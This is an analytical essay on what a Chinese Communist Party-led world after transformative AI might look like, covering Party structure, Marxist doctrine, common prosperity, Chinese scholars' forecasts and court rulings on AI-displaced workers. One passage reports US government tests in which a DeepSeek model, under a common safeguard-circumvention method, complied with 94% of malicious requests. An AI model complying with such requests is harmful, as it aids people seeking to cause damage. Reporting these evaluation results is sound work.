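# What a world led by the Chinese Communist Party after transformative AI would look like

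## What the question is and how it can be answered

The Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or simply the Party) has ruled China since 1949. Since about 2024, people who work on artificial intelligence and on policy towards China have argued over how the Party would use its power if it led the world through the arrival of AI that can do most human work, and emerged with great wealth and control of that AI. They ask how it would treat its critics, its minorities, people in other countries, and the open argument through which societies change their moral views. How likely China is to take the lead, and how such a world would compare with one led from Washington, are separate questions.

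Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because it can do most of the work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. Many writers also use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for a system that roughly matches people across all kinds of tasks. Much of what the Party might do with AI requires only transformative AI. For example, a state that gets its income from automated factories can stop depending on its workers, even without superintelligence. Forecasts of conquest usually assume superintelligence.

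### What "CCP-led" can mean

Writers on the subject shift between three meanings of a "CCP-led" future. The weakest is that the Party keeps control of a China rich in AI. This could happen even if American companies stayed ahead, since a country can run its police and factories on the second-best systems. A stronger meaning is pre-eminence, in which China becomes the leading power, perhaps the richest, and many other countries run its AI, but it still has rivals that can bargain with it and hurt it. The strongest is that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival.

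Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could produce such a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years better destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Superintelligence, he argues, would amount to billions of automated scientists and could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

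The argument depends mostly on that last step. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is not evidence of what a technological lead does to a country that has them, and the submarine-hunting sensors and the drones are conjecture. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. His argument makes a decisive advantage possible, but it is a much bigger assumption than the other two.

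Forecasts about dissidents, Uyghurs, churches or university courses inside China assume only the most modest meaning of a world "led" by the Party, and they don't depend on which country is ahead. Forecasts about foreigners assume a stronger meaning. A pre-eminent China could press its preferences on countries that depend on its technology, but those countries could turn to another supplier. Only a decisive advantage would let the Party govern them against their will. The fear that the Party's values might become permanent for all humanity also assumes a decisive advantage, because as long as independent states exist, people in China can compare their own government with others.

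The question of whether security would make the Party gentler falls in between. AI might end the Party's fear of revolt at home even without a lead over the United States. Its fear of foreign containment would go away only if no foreign power could contain it.

### The party-state

The Chinese Communist Party holds real power in China, rather than the legislature, cabinet, courts or president. The US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) calls the country a Leninist party-state. Party and government hierarchies run side by side down to small towns, and at each level the Party leader outranks the government one, as a provincial Party secretary does the governor. The same people often hold posts in both hierarchies, so the existence of a separate Chinese state is "only nominal", according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*.

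The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population, all of whom applied and passed vetting. A Central Committee of 205 ranks above them, and above that is the Politburo, whose seven-man Standing Committee makes the most important decisions. Each of the seven also runs part of the system. One is premier and heads the government, another heads the legislature, and a third heads the discipline commission that investigates Party members. A single Party commission oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors, the police and the security service. The armed forces formally serve the Party, not the country. On paper, then, nobody outside the Party leadership has the authority to refuse its orders, including any about AI.

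It is also unclear how many people in the leadership can refuse Xi Jinping. Xi, born in 1953, has been the Party's general secretary and chairman of the commission that commands the military since 2012, and president since 2013. The presidency carries few powers, but it was the only one of these posts with a constitutional term limit, two consecutive terms, which the legislature removed in March 2018. Xi then broke the norm of the preceding decades by taking third terms in his Party posts in 2022 and as president in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, he has not indicated whether he will seek another term in his Party posts at the congress due in the second half of 2027. His purge of senior officers since 2023 has left only one uniformed member actively serving under him on the military commission. Any forecast about the Party therefore depends partly on Xi and partly on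 a successor whom nobody can yet name.

The Party calls the safety of its rule political security. In an official formula from a 2025 government white paper, given in English by the state newspaper China Daily, the people's security is the "ultimate goal" of national security and political security is its "fundamental task". The full Chinese text equates political security with the continuation of Party rule, according to International Campaign for Tibet's *CCP regime dominance at the core of China's national security*. The group opposes Beijing, but its reading here is plausible. If everything else, including the people's security, depends on Party rule, then Party rule comes first whenever the two seem to conflict. An official who reasons this way can say in good faith that the people are the goal and still treat a peaceful call for elections as a threat to national security.

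### How the question arose

In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner warns that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." His argument begins with the decisive advantage, then turns to rule within the country. Dictatorships have ended through coups and uprisings, he reasons, and a leader whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would face neither, so his rule could become permanent. Aschenbrenner infers what the leader would do with such power from the Party's record: the reverence for Mao, the camps in Xinjiang, the end of a free Hong Kong, and mass surveillance.

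He makes two qualifications that people who repeat the line tend to drop. He writes that he does not know the Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even with superintelligence. He also does not rest the case on American values being superior. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants to keep the competition and error correction that a dictatorship would shut down. This makes the argument harder to dismiss as patriotism, but the argument then depends on whether the Party can correct its own errors. He asserts that it would not, and does not examine how it has done so in the past.

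*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, asked whether anyone had ever justified that assumption. The poster was neither American nor Chinese and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under either system. One reply argued that a government that suppressed information about the origins of COVID would probably also hide early warnings about a dangerous AI. Others pointed to the courts, press and elections that limit an American president. Another argued instead that the Party would share AI's wealth more equally, and that this matters far more than free speech.

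Perhaps the most useful reply was that hardly anyone ever decides between AGI in America and AGI in China, and that the decisions people face are more like whether China gets there three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. If that is right, policy mostly affects how strong China is relative to its rivals, and the Party would probably control an AI-rich China in nearly every scenario, including the ones its opponents would count as victories.

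Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) supports this, though the company, which develops the Claude models, drew a different lesson. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the good one, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state has adopted AI faster than America has, Chinese military hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba serve much of the Global South.

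The scenarios look more alike when judged by the three meanings of "CCP-led". In the good one, China has roughly the AI in 2029 or 2030 that America had in 2028, so the Party still ends up with transformative AI. In the bad one, the two countries are near parity. In its introduction, Anthropic raises the possibility of China "even overtaking America", but the scenario itself has no Chinese lead, let alone a decisive one.

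Anthropic gives several reasons to fear even parity. Authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI may remove that need. China has already used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, and has exported such tools to other autocracies. A close race would also tempt laboratories on both sides to skip safety work, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories already do less of it. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are for today's products. The bad scenario covers hacking, military balance and market share, but includes almost nothing about what the Party would do with its own population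 once it had transformative AI.

Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion. It sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it asks Washington for tighter chip controls, penalties for "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of someone else's) and support for exports of American AI, all of which would help its business. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, also from May 2026, traces how American technology companies have used the Chinese threat since 2018 to argue for contracts and against regulation. It notes that Aschenbrenner went on to found a hedge fund, reportedly managing over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic. Such interests do not make a claim false, but they are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere. The people who have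 said the most about a Chinese lead have also mostly wanted to prevent one, which does not require working out in detail what it would be like.

In June 2026 another LessWrong essay took up the 2025 question and doubted the usual answer. Its writer expected China to lose the race but no longer thought a Chinese win would be much worse than an American one. The essay argues that a party preoccupied with holding power has a strong motive to stop an AI that escapes human control, and that the present distribution of wealth in America gives little reason to expect an American superintelligence to enrich everyone. This fairly challenges complacency about the United States. But the essay mostly compares the two countries, and it describes the Party's likely conduct in little more detail than Anthropic does.

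In May 2026, Anthropic estimated, with uncertainty, that the best American AI systems were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones. It attributed the gap mainly to chips, citing an analysis in which Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Few dispute that American systems are ahead, but this estimate of the gap comes from an interested party, and the gap could change within months.

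### The evidence and its weaknesses

Nobody has observed a one-party state with transformative AI. The evidence is indirect, and there are broadly three kinds of it.

One is stated doctrine, meaning what the Party says its purpose is, in texts ranging from Marxist accounts of abundance to white papers on security. Doctrine deserves more attention than outsiders usually give it, since the Party trains its officials in it. But the Party writes differently for different audiences. The English summary of the 2025 white paper emphasizes the people and is milder than the Chinese text, so a forecaster who reads only what the Party writes for foreigners will get a kinder picture. Doctrine also covers little about transformative AI. As Transformer reports, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released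 in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. These plans don't state what the Party would want from superintelligence, and it may not have decided.

Past conduct is harder to fake. Aschenbrenner relies on it, and much of it is well documented. The evidence of what the police did in Xinjiang, for example, does not depend on how official documents are translated. But it is hard to know which conduct to project forward. The Party presided over the famine of 1959 to 1961 and over one of the fastest reductions in poverty on record. It did both under pressures that transformative AI might lift, such as the need for growth, fear of unrest and dependence on foreign markets. If the Party represses because it feels insecure, its record overstates how repressive a secure Party would be. If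 it has held back because repression would harm its own interests, the record understates how repressive it would be without that constraint. The record alone cannot settle which is true, but it does include episodes in which the Party became more or less secure, or in which repression became more or less harmful to its interests. Those episodes are better evidence than a list of abuses.

The remaining method is to reason from incentives, asking what a ruler would do once the constraints change. Anthropic's point about enforcers is an argument of this kind. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (Oscar Delaney, 2025) uses the same method to suggest the opposite, that a government nobody could overthrow might stop bothering about speech, though it adds that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed in practice. Sensible people can reach opposite forecasts from the same change because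 predicting from incentives requires an assumption about what the ruler wants, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from doctrine and conduct.

Arguments from incentives have also failed before on a similar question about China. According to Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), few observers twenty years ago expected the country to become a serious technological rival to the United States, because they thought authoritarian governments could not foster innovation. This was a reasonable theory of autocracies in general, since control discourages people who have new ideas. But the Party kept both control and innovation by changing its methods more than the forecasters expected.

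## What Party doctrine says abundance is for

The Party takes its theory of history, which ends in abundance, from Karl Marx. His best-known account of what would replace capitalism is in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, which he wrote in 1875 to attack a German workers' party's draft platform. He expected the new society to come in two phases.

In the first phase, workers own the land and factories in common but still share out goods according to work. Society sets part of the product aside to replace worn-out machines, expand production, insure against disasters, run schools and health services, and support people who cannot work. Each worker then gets a certificate for the hours he has put in and exchanges it for goods that took as many hours to make. Marx thought this was an advance on capitalism but still unfair, because a worker who was born stronger gets more, and a parent lives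 worse than a childless worker who puts in the same hours and receives the same amount.

In the higher phase of communism, people receive what they need, whatever they contribute. Marx wrote that this would be possible only once people were no longer tied to a single trade, the divide between mental and manual work had gone, and work had become "life's prime want", something people do for its own sake. Production would also have to grow, together with "the all-around development of the individual", until wealth was abundant.

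Transformative AI could plausibly supply the wealth, and it might end the division of labour by doing the labour itself. It is much less clear that it would make people want to work. Marx expected people to grow more capable as production grew, but AI might leave their abilities unused. He also thought it was a mistake to focus mainly on distribution, because ownership of the means of production determines who gets what. He wrote that a man who owns nothing but his ability to work can live only with the owners' permission. If machines do the work, that man can no longer sell his labour, and his position depends entirely on who controls the machines.

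### How the Party moved the date

In August 1958 the Party's leaders thought China might reach the higher phase fairly soon. The Central Committee resolved to merge farm co-operatives into "people's communes" of about two thousand households each, which would run farming, industry, trade, schools and militia together. According to the resolution, printed in Foreign Languages Press' *People's Communes in China* (1958), communism was "no longer a remote future event". The leaders expected ownership by the whole people to take three or four years in some places and five or six years or longer in others. Distribution by need would follow "after a number of years". Party theorists presented the communes as a shortcut, and according to a CIA study this claim strained the alliance with the Soviet Union. The leaders were confident because of reports that harvests had doubled, or in some places multiplied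 more than tenfold. The reports were wildly inflated, and a famine followed.

The Central Committee mostly copied Marx's conditions for communism, but added that the "communist consciousness and morality" of the whole people must rise to a much higher level. This condition is much broader than the change in attitudes to work that Marx expected, and somebody has to judge whether the people have met it.

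After Mao's death the Party brought back markets and private business, and it needed to explain why a socialist party would do that. At the 13th Party Congress in late 1987, acting General Secretary Zhao Ziyang presented the theory of the "primary stage of socialism". Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, had said that year that socialism is the first stage of communism and that China was still in the underdeveloped part of socialism. Zhao's report said this stage would last at least a hundred years, counted from the 1950s, and the task in the meantime was economic growth. The congress adopted a plan to double the 1980 national product and then quadruple it, according to China Daily's *The 13th National Congress* (2010). The Los Angeles Times' *China's New Economic Plan* (1987) called the theory a justification for anything that contributes to economic growth.

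In a speech to the new Central Committee on 5 January 2013, less than two months after taking over the Party, Xi Jinping called communism its "ultimate goal" and criticized members who thought it an illusion (Xi 2024, *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*). He also said it was unrealistic to expect communism overnight. He quoted Deng's estimate that consolidating socialism would take "a dozen or even several dozens" of generations, and pointed out that only about seventy had passed since Confucius. At that rate, a dozen generations is more than four hundred years, and several dozen is more than a thousand.

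Xi's test of officials' commitment to communism was whether they served the people, worked hard, stayed honest and put hardship before comfort. An official could pass it without doing anything to bring distribution by need closer. Xi also told officials to correct ideas that run ahead of the present stage.

In 29 years the Party went from expecting communism fairly soon to expecting the primary stage of socialism alone to last at least into the 2050s, and it made both judgments itself. AI could lead it to change the date again. But the Party could also keep the date without contradicting its theory, because even if goods became abundant, the leaders could say that the people's consciousness was not yet high enough.

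### Common prosperity and the fear of idleness

The Party's nearer-term promise is common prosperity, Xi's programme for narrowing inequality under Party direction. The phrase goes back to Mao in the 1950s, and Deng used it often in the 1980s. In an August 2021 speech, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), Xi defined it as prosperity for everyone, both material and non-material, and ruled out "rigid egalitarianism". He wanted equal access to basic public services by 2035 and common prosperity "basically achieved" by the middle of the century, with gaps in income and consumption narrowed to what he called an appropriate range.

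Xi argued for the programme on the grounds that better-paid and better-educated workers raise productivity, that countries that let inequality grow have suffered division and populism, and that prosperity for all would strengthen the foundations of the Party's long-term rule. He saw no conflict between these aims, and there may be none while the Party needs productive workers and a contented public.

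In the same speech he warned that the government must not promise too much and that, even when China is richer, it must avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Good Authority, a political science site, translates this more bluntly as "supporting lazy people through welfarism". According to Quartz, "welfarism" in China usually implies tolerance of the lazy and a belief that benefits put Westerners off working. Xi also criticized "lying flat", young people's slang for giving up on a competition they feel they cannot win. Han Wenxiu, a senior economic official, repeated the warning about welfarism while reassuring businesses that the Party would not be "killing the rich", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's common prosperity push does not mean 'killing the rich', official says*.

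It is hard to say what this warning would mean in an economy that did not need workers. It combines three worries. The first is cost. An article carried by China Daily (2021) says large and continuous welfare spending raises the tax burden on companies and individuals. Abundant AI output would remove most of this worry. The second is that people on generous benefits might not take jobs, which would also stop being a concern if there were few jobs to take. The third is moral. Xi said that a happy life comes through hard work, and people could still believe that after the work had disappeared.

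A leadership that cared mainly about cost and incentives could therefore drop the warning without embarrassment. It could call payments to everyone a dividend from public property and quote Marx, who expected the share of output going to schools and health to grow as the new society developed. A leadership moved by the moral worry would be more likely to invent work or attach duties to the payments, such as study, volunteering or good conduct. Xi's phrase "even in the future" suggests that the moral worry is real for him. But in that 2021 remark he was imagining a richer China where people still had jobs, so it is weak evidence of what he would think if they had none.

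Xi also tied common prosperity to "well-rounded human development", the Party's version of Marx's idea of the all-round development of the individual. Marx linked this idea to people no longer being confined to a single trade, and presumably they would find out for themselves what they could become. Xi promised cultural services to meet people's "diverse" demands, but he wanted core socialist values, the twelve official values the Party adopted in 2012, to have a guiding role, with more education in patriotism and collectivism. If machines freed people from work, officials who held this view would not regard how people spent their free time as a private matter.

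### The dated plans

The goals that Party leaders have set dates for concern national strength and modernization. In his 2013 speech, Xi said China should be a "prosperous, strong, democratic, culturally advanced, and harmonious" socialist country by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The Party also aims to "basically" achieve socialist modernization by 2035. Neither goal involves distribution by need, and on the 1987 timetable 2049 would still fall within the primary stage or near its end.

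AI's place in these plans comes from a Marxist theory of history. "Productive forces" are the tools, skills and knowledge people use to produce things, and "relations of production" are the arrangements of ownership, command and reward under which they do it. In Marx's theory, the forces outgrow the relations, which then have to change. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how Deng counted technology as a productive force in its own right and made it the core of his modernization programme. Since 2023, Xi has used the phrase "new quality productive forces" for growth that comes from advanced technology rather than from adding more labour and capital.

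In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out how AI should serve this in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035. It also expects revolutionary leaps in productive forces and "profound transformations in the relations of production". The second is a very large claim to a Marxist because it means that ownership and command will change, but the cabinet does not describe how.

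The cabinet's detailed plans are more cautious. It wants AI to create new jobs, and it tells officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards fields that will hire people. It also wants to use AI for national security and for early warning of threats to public security. The numerical targets measure how widely China uses AI, and there is no target for the promise that everyone will share the benefits. The government wrote these plans expecting AI to make workers more productive, as perhaps any government would have in 2025.

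### What Chinese scholars expect from AI

Some Chinese scholars have gone further than the planners. Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy* that AI is moving productivity towards the communist stage that Marx's followers envisaged, with prices falling and abundance replacing scarcity. Di often meets officials from the state planning commission and the foreign ministry, so his essay matters beyond academia. However, it isn't Party doctrine, and his forecast is grim.

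Di says industrialization turned coachmen into drivers and created far more jobs for drivers than there had ever been for coachmen. He argues that AI destroys jobs without replacing them, because robots will build and repair the robots. In his account, humanity then divides into people who control AI and people whom it controls. The controllers live long, healthy and intelligent lives, while the others are poor, ignorant and sick and live inside an illusion designed for them. A job becomes a privilege, and most people contribute to society mainly by consuming and by giving each other emotional support. Di's test of whether a country is truly socialist is how far apart the two groups are. He counts "a sham form of socialism" among the possibilities but does not say which countries he means.

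Di doubts that distribution by need would follow. He thinks Marx's followers underestimated the darker side of human nature. Once the rulers no longer need most people's labour, he expects "distribution according to disruption", in which the groups that most alarm the ruling class get the most subsidies and privileges. This is a shrewd guess about a government that buys off protest, but it depends on the rulers still having something to fear. If AI also did the policing, as Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect, disruptive groups might get nothing, and ordinary people would lose the only leverage they have in his scenario.

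Di also thinks that superintelligence may never arrive and American hopes for it are inflating a bubble. The divided society he describes would require only AI that replaces most workers.

Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accepts in a 2026 article in the journal *Marxist Philosophy* that AI can greatly surpass human thought and will replace more and more of it (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). But he thinks AI will have difficulty replacing it completely, because human thought grows out of social life and practice and keeps developing. He also argues that the social system shapes how people use AI, and that humans will surely be able to control AI because they could create it.

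Wang's point about social systems is standard Marxism, and it lets a Party theorist blame AI's harms on capitalism. It could equally support Di's criticism, since Di wants to judge a socialist country by what AI does to its people. Wang's argument about control is weak because people have made many things they could not control, and his confidence would reassure officials who have not thought much about the risk.

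### Does the doctrine guide policy?

Scholars disagree about how much this doctrine matters to the leadership. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that ideology drives policy and that changes in Xi's language tend to come before changes in policy. He calls Xi's outlook "Marxist nationalism", which combines tighter Party control and a more statist economy with an assertive foreign policy. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung give the Marxism much less weight in *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024). They also think Xi means what he says, but that he cares about the Party's supremacy, his own supremacy within it, and China's greatness. Both accounts take his commitment to Party rule seriously, so they disagree mainly over whether Marx's economics and the future Marx promised have any influence.

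The 2013 speech gives each side some support. Tanner Greer, who introduced and translated it in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), noticed that Xi used the religious vocabulary of faith, devotion and sacrifice. Xi was speaking behind closed doors to the Party's elite, whom he had less reason to flatter with slogans. But Greer found very little Marxist argument for calling China's system socialist. He was struck more by Xi's conviction that he leads a system distinct from the capitalist world. The Party published the fuller text only in 2019, and nobody outside the Party knows what it changed.

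Rudd's view fits the events of 2021 fairly well. By August, regulators had been punishing large private companies for most of a year, and the government had accepted heavy losses in the market value of some of China's most successful firms. A leadership interested only in growth would probably have stopped sooner. But Kewalramani, in *Can Xi Jinping Achieve 'Common Prosperity'?*, observes that the August 2021 meeting on common prosperity supplied a framework for a campaign that was already nearly a year old. A desire to keep private companies from rivaling the Party's power would explain the campaign as well as Marxism does. Xi's speech that month praised entrepreneurs and, as Good Authority noted, contained little anti-capitalism. He also called for trials of a property tax, which would have cost well-off urban families money, but in March 2022 the finance ministry said the time was not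 right to extend the trials that year. The doctrine indicated the direction of policy but was a poor guide to how far it would go.

The strongest evidence that the doctrine is decoration is the phrase "primary stage", because Zhao explained why he chose it. In the memoir he left after years of house arrest, he recalled considering two other explanations for bringing back markets. One was that China had adopted socialism too early and should go back a step, and the other was that it had skipped capitalism and had to make up the missed lesson. He thought both had some merit, but they would have started a dispute over theory, could not have won approval, and might have ended the reforms. "Primary stage" let the Party call the previous thirty years socialist while freeing it from orthodox socialist rules.

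That is about as close to an admission as a former Party leader could come. It also shows that doctrine had some influence. Zhao could not simply say that markets worked better, and he spent much of the spring of 1987 looking for wording the Party could accept. Leaders did not derive the policy from doctrine, but doctrine limited how they could defend it, and a policy nobody could defend would have failed.

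If doctrine works this way, the Party could adapt its economic theory to AI quite easily. If leaders wanted to pay everyone an income, or let private companies own the most powerful systems, theorists would find a way to justify it. Leaders have been much less flexible about who rules. In the same remarks that placed China in the underdeveloped stage, Deng ruled out giving up the Party's leadership and predicted chaos without it. Bequelin writes that the constitution's Four Cardinal Principles, which include Party leadership and the socialist road, rule out any political challenge to the Party's monopoly on power.

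### Who decides what people need

Distributing goods "to each according to his needs" would still require someone to decide what counts as a need. Some things would stay scarce however good the robots were, such as homes in central Beijing, computing power and positions of authority. Others, such as uncensored foreign news, are already abundant, but the Party restricts them for political reasons. By contrast, a worker with one of Marx's certificates could choose his own goods from the common stock, and a person with money can buy things an official thinks foolish.

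Marx did not say who would decide what people need, and the Party's texts leave that to the Party by default. In the 2021 speech, Xi spoke of "excessively high" and "unreasonable" incomes and an "appropriate" gap, but he gave no procedure for citizens to dispute what those words mean. Under abundance, the same vocabulary could justify very generous provision, but it could also justify deciding that a believer needs housing and medicine and does not need a church outside Party control.

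The other large gap concerns the Party's own future. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, expected the state to "dissolve of itself and disappear" under socialism, because he thought it existed to keep down enemies and would have no purpose without them. Mao applied this to the Party in 1949, writing in *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* that parties and the machinery of the state would wither away once classes had gone. In his speeches of 2013 and 2021, Xi does not say that either will wither away. He presents communism as something the Party will lead people towards over many generations, and treats the collapse of the Soviet party as a disaster to avoid.

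Even in 1958, when the Central Committee thought communism was near and wrote that the state would eventually "play no role internally", it planned for the Party to stay. It wanted to merge local government with the communes, which it called the future "basic social units in communist society", and to make each township's Party committee the commune's Party committee.

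## What wealth that needs no workers would do to the Party's bargain with the population

People who study China often describe an unwritten bargain in which the Party provides order and rising incomes and most people leave politics to it. This is a simplification, since nobody agreed to the bargain and the police enforce the public's side of it. But the Party has practical reasons to keep incomes rising, because it needs the population's work, savings and taxes and fears what people might do if their lives got worse. If AI did most of the work, the Party could have labour-independent wealth, meaning state income that does not depend on the population's work or taxes. It would then need people much less, and might also fear them less.

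### What people get now

Chinese households consume around 40% of GDP, according to The Standard's *China aims to spur consumption in first five-year blueprint*, compared with about two-thirds in the United States. Much of the rest goes into factories, property and infrastructure, because Chinese leaders have favoured investment and exports for decades. Households also save a lot, which The Business Times' *Xi eyes consumers to lead new era for China’s unbalanced economy* attributes partly to a meagre safety net, especially in the countryside. They keep most of these savings in state-controlled banks, which lend heavily to the industries and local governments that the Party wants to support.

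The labour ministry's accounts for 2023 imply that retired urban employees, including civil servants, received an average pension of a little over 3,700 yuan a month (about $520). The scheme for farmers and for townspeople without formal jobs paid its 173 million recipients an average of about 220 yuan a month (about $30). Urban employees and their employers pay in far more, which explains part of the gap. But many of the farmers now receiving the smaller pension spent their working lives selling grain to the state at low fixed prices, which helped pay for China's early industry.

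Household registration, or hukou, adds to the inequality by tying a person's claim on schools, health insurance and welfare to the place where their family is registered. In 2023 about 66% of the population lived in towns and cities, but only about 48% had urban registration, a gap of roughly 250 million people. Smaller cities have made registration much easier, but the largest still ration it.

The Party has done more for the very poorest. In February 2021 Xi Jinping announced that 98.99 million rural people had escaped poverty under the national standard since 2012. Officials listed poor households by name, moved more than nine million people out of remote areas, and spent about 1.6 trillion yuan. The standard was low for a middle-income country, at about $2.30 a day after adjusting for prices, and in 2020 the premier, Li Keqiang, said that 600 million people had incomes of around 1,000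 yuan a month. The campaign showed that the Party could find poor people household by household when its leaders demanded it. It is weaker evidence that the Party would give people money to spend as they like, since much of the effort went into roads, housing and jobs.

The state raises most of its taxes from companies. In 2024 value-added tax brought in about 38% of tax revenue and corporate income tax about 23%, compared with about 8% from personal income tax. A factory run by robots would still owe VAT and corporate income tax. Pensions and health insurance would be harder to fund, because they rely on payroll contributions, which would disappear along with the jobs. VAT revenue also depends on domestic sales, since China refunds much of the tax on exports. The Party could solve both problems by taxing AI companies' profits or by owning the companies. China could therefore probably stop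 depending on its workers with less upheaval than a European country that relies on income tax.

For many young people the bargain is already failing. The official unemployment rate for ages 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing it and introduced a new method that leaves out students. According to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026), the new rate peaked at 18.9% in August 2025 and returned to that level a year later. By October 2026 it had fallen to 17.2%, compared with 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026).

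AI is only part of the cause of youth unemployment in China. In *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026), Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, blames weak demand as well as AI at work, in a year with a record 12.7 million graduates. *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* (张, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report, adds that high-tech industry creates fewer jobs than property or services and that a smaller share of its output goes to wages. So the growth the Party most wants already does less for workers than the growth it is replacing. The government is still responding with jobs, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to find new work for 25 million unemployed people in cities and limit AI's harm to employment, according to 24 Chasa's *Безработицата в китайските градове спадна до 5,1% през октомври* (2026).

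### Workers whom AI has replaced

Chinese courts have begun to protect some of these workers. In late April 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled on the case of a man surnamed Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models for illegal material until his employer automated the work. According to Thubron's *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers*, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. He turned down 311,695 yuan in severance and won at arbitration and then in two courts.

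Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The Hangzhou judges held that adopting AI does not count, because it is a business decision that an employer makes voluntarily. A Beijing court had reasoned the same way in December 2025 in the case of a man who collected map data.

A court in Guangzhou also sided with the worker, but on narrower grounds. A company had abolished a graphic designer's job, arguing that AI could do it, and the court ordered about 35,000 yuan in compensation on top of the severance. The judge explained in *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (工人日报, Workers' Daily, 2026) that such cases have no single answer. Courts must ask whether the technology's takeover of the job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, and whether the job's function has permanently gone,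 with no way to keep the worker on through retraining or a transfer. The company lost because it still needed designers and could not prove that it had offered this one another post.

The designer won largely because AI could do only part of the work. An employer whose AI could do all of it, and who had no other post to offer, would have a better case under the Guangzhou test. The Hangzhou reasoning would protect workers for longer, since installing AI is always a choice. But lower-court rulings do not bind other Chinese courts, and the labour law has a separate procedure that permits mass layoffs for reasons including major technological innovation. The Supreme People's Court issued its first rules on AI disputes in September 2026. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) describes provisions on patents, voice cloning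 and self-driving cars but none on dismissal.

Chinese courts answer to the Party, so the rulings probably reflect its wish to slow layoffs. Semafor's *Chinese court says AI displacement is no excuse for firings* (2026) quotes a state media commentator who warned that employees should not become "fish on a chopping block". But the same leadership is pushing companies to adopt AI, and *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) cites that push as a reason workers remain vulnerable. The rulings make employers pay for the transition at no cost to the state, and they don't help graduates who never get hired.

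### Rulers who do not need their people

The best-studied rulers whose wealth needs few workers are those of oil states. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than on taxing its people. Later writers argued that because a small workforce can produce the oil, the ruler does not need a productive population and can keep taxes low. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how he spends the money, and less to withhold if he refuses. He can also use the oil money to buy support and fund the police.

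The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to score lower on a ten-point scale of democracy five years later, after allowing for their income, their earlier score and several other factors. The pattern held beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments tax less and spend more, it paid for repression, and it made countries rich without the education and specialized work that usually help people to organize.

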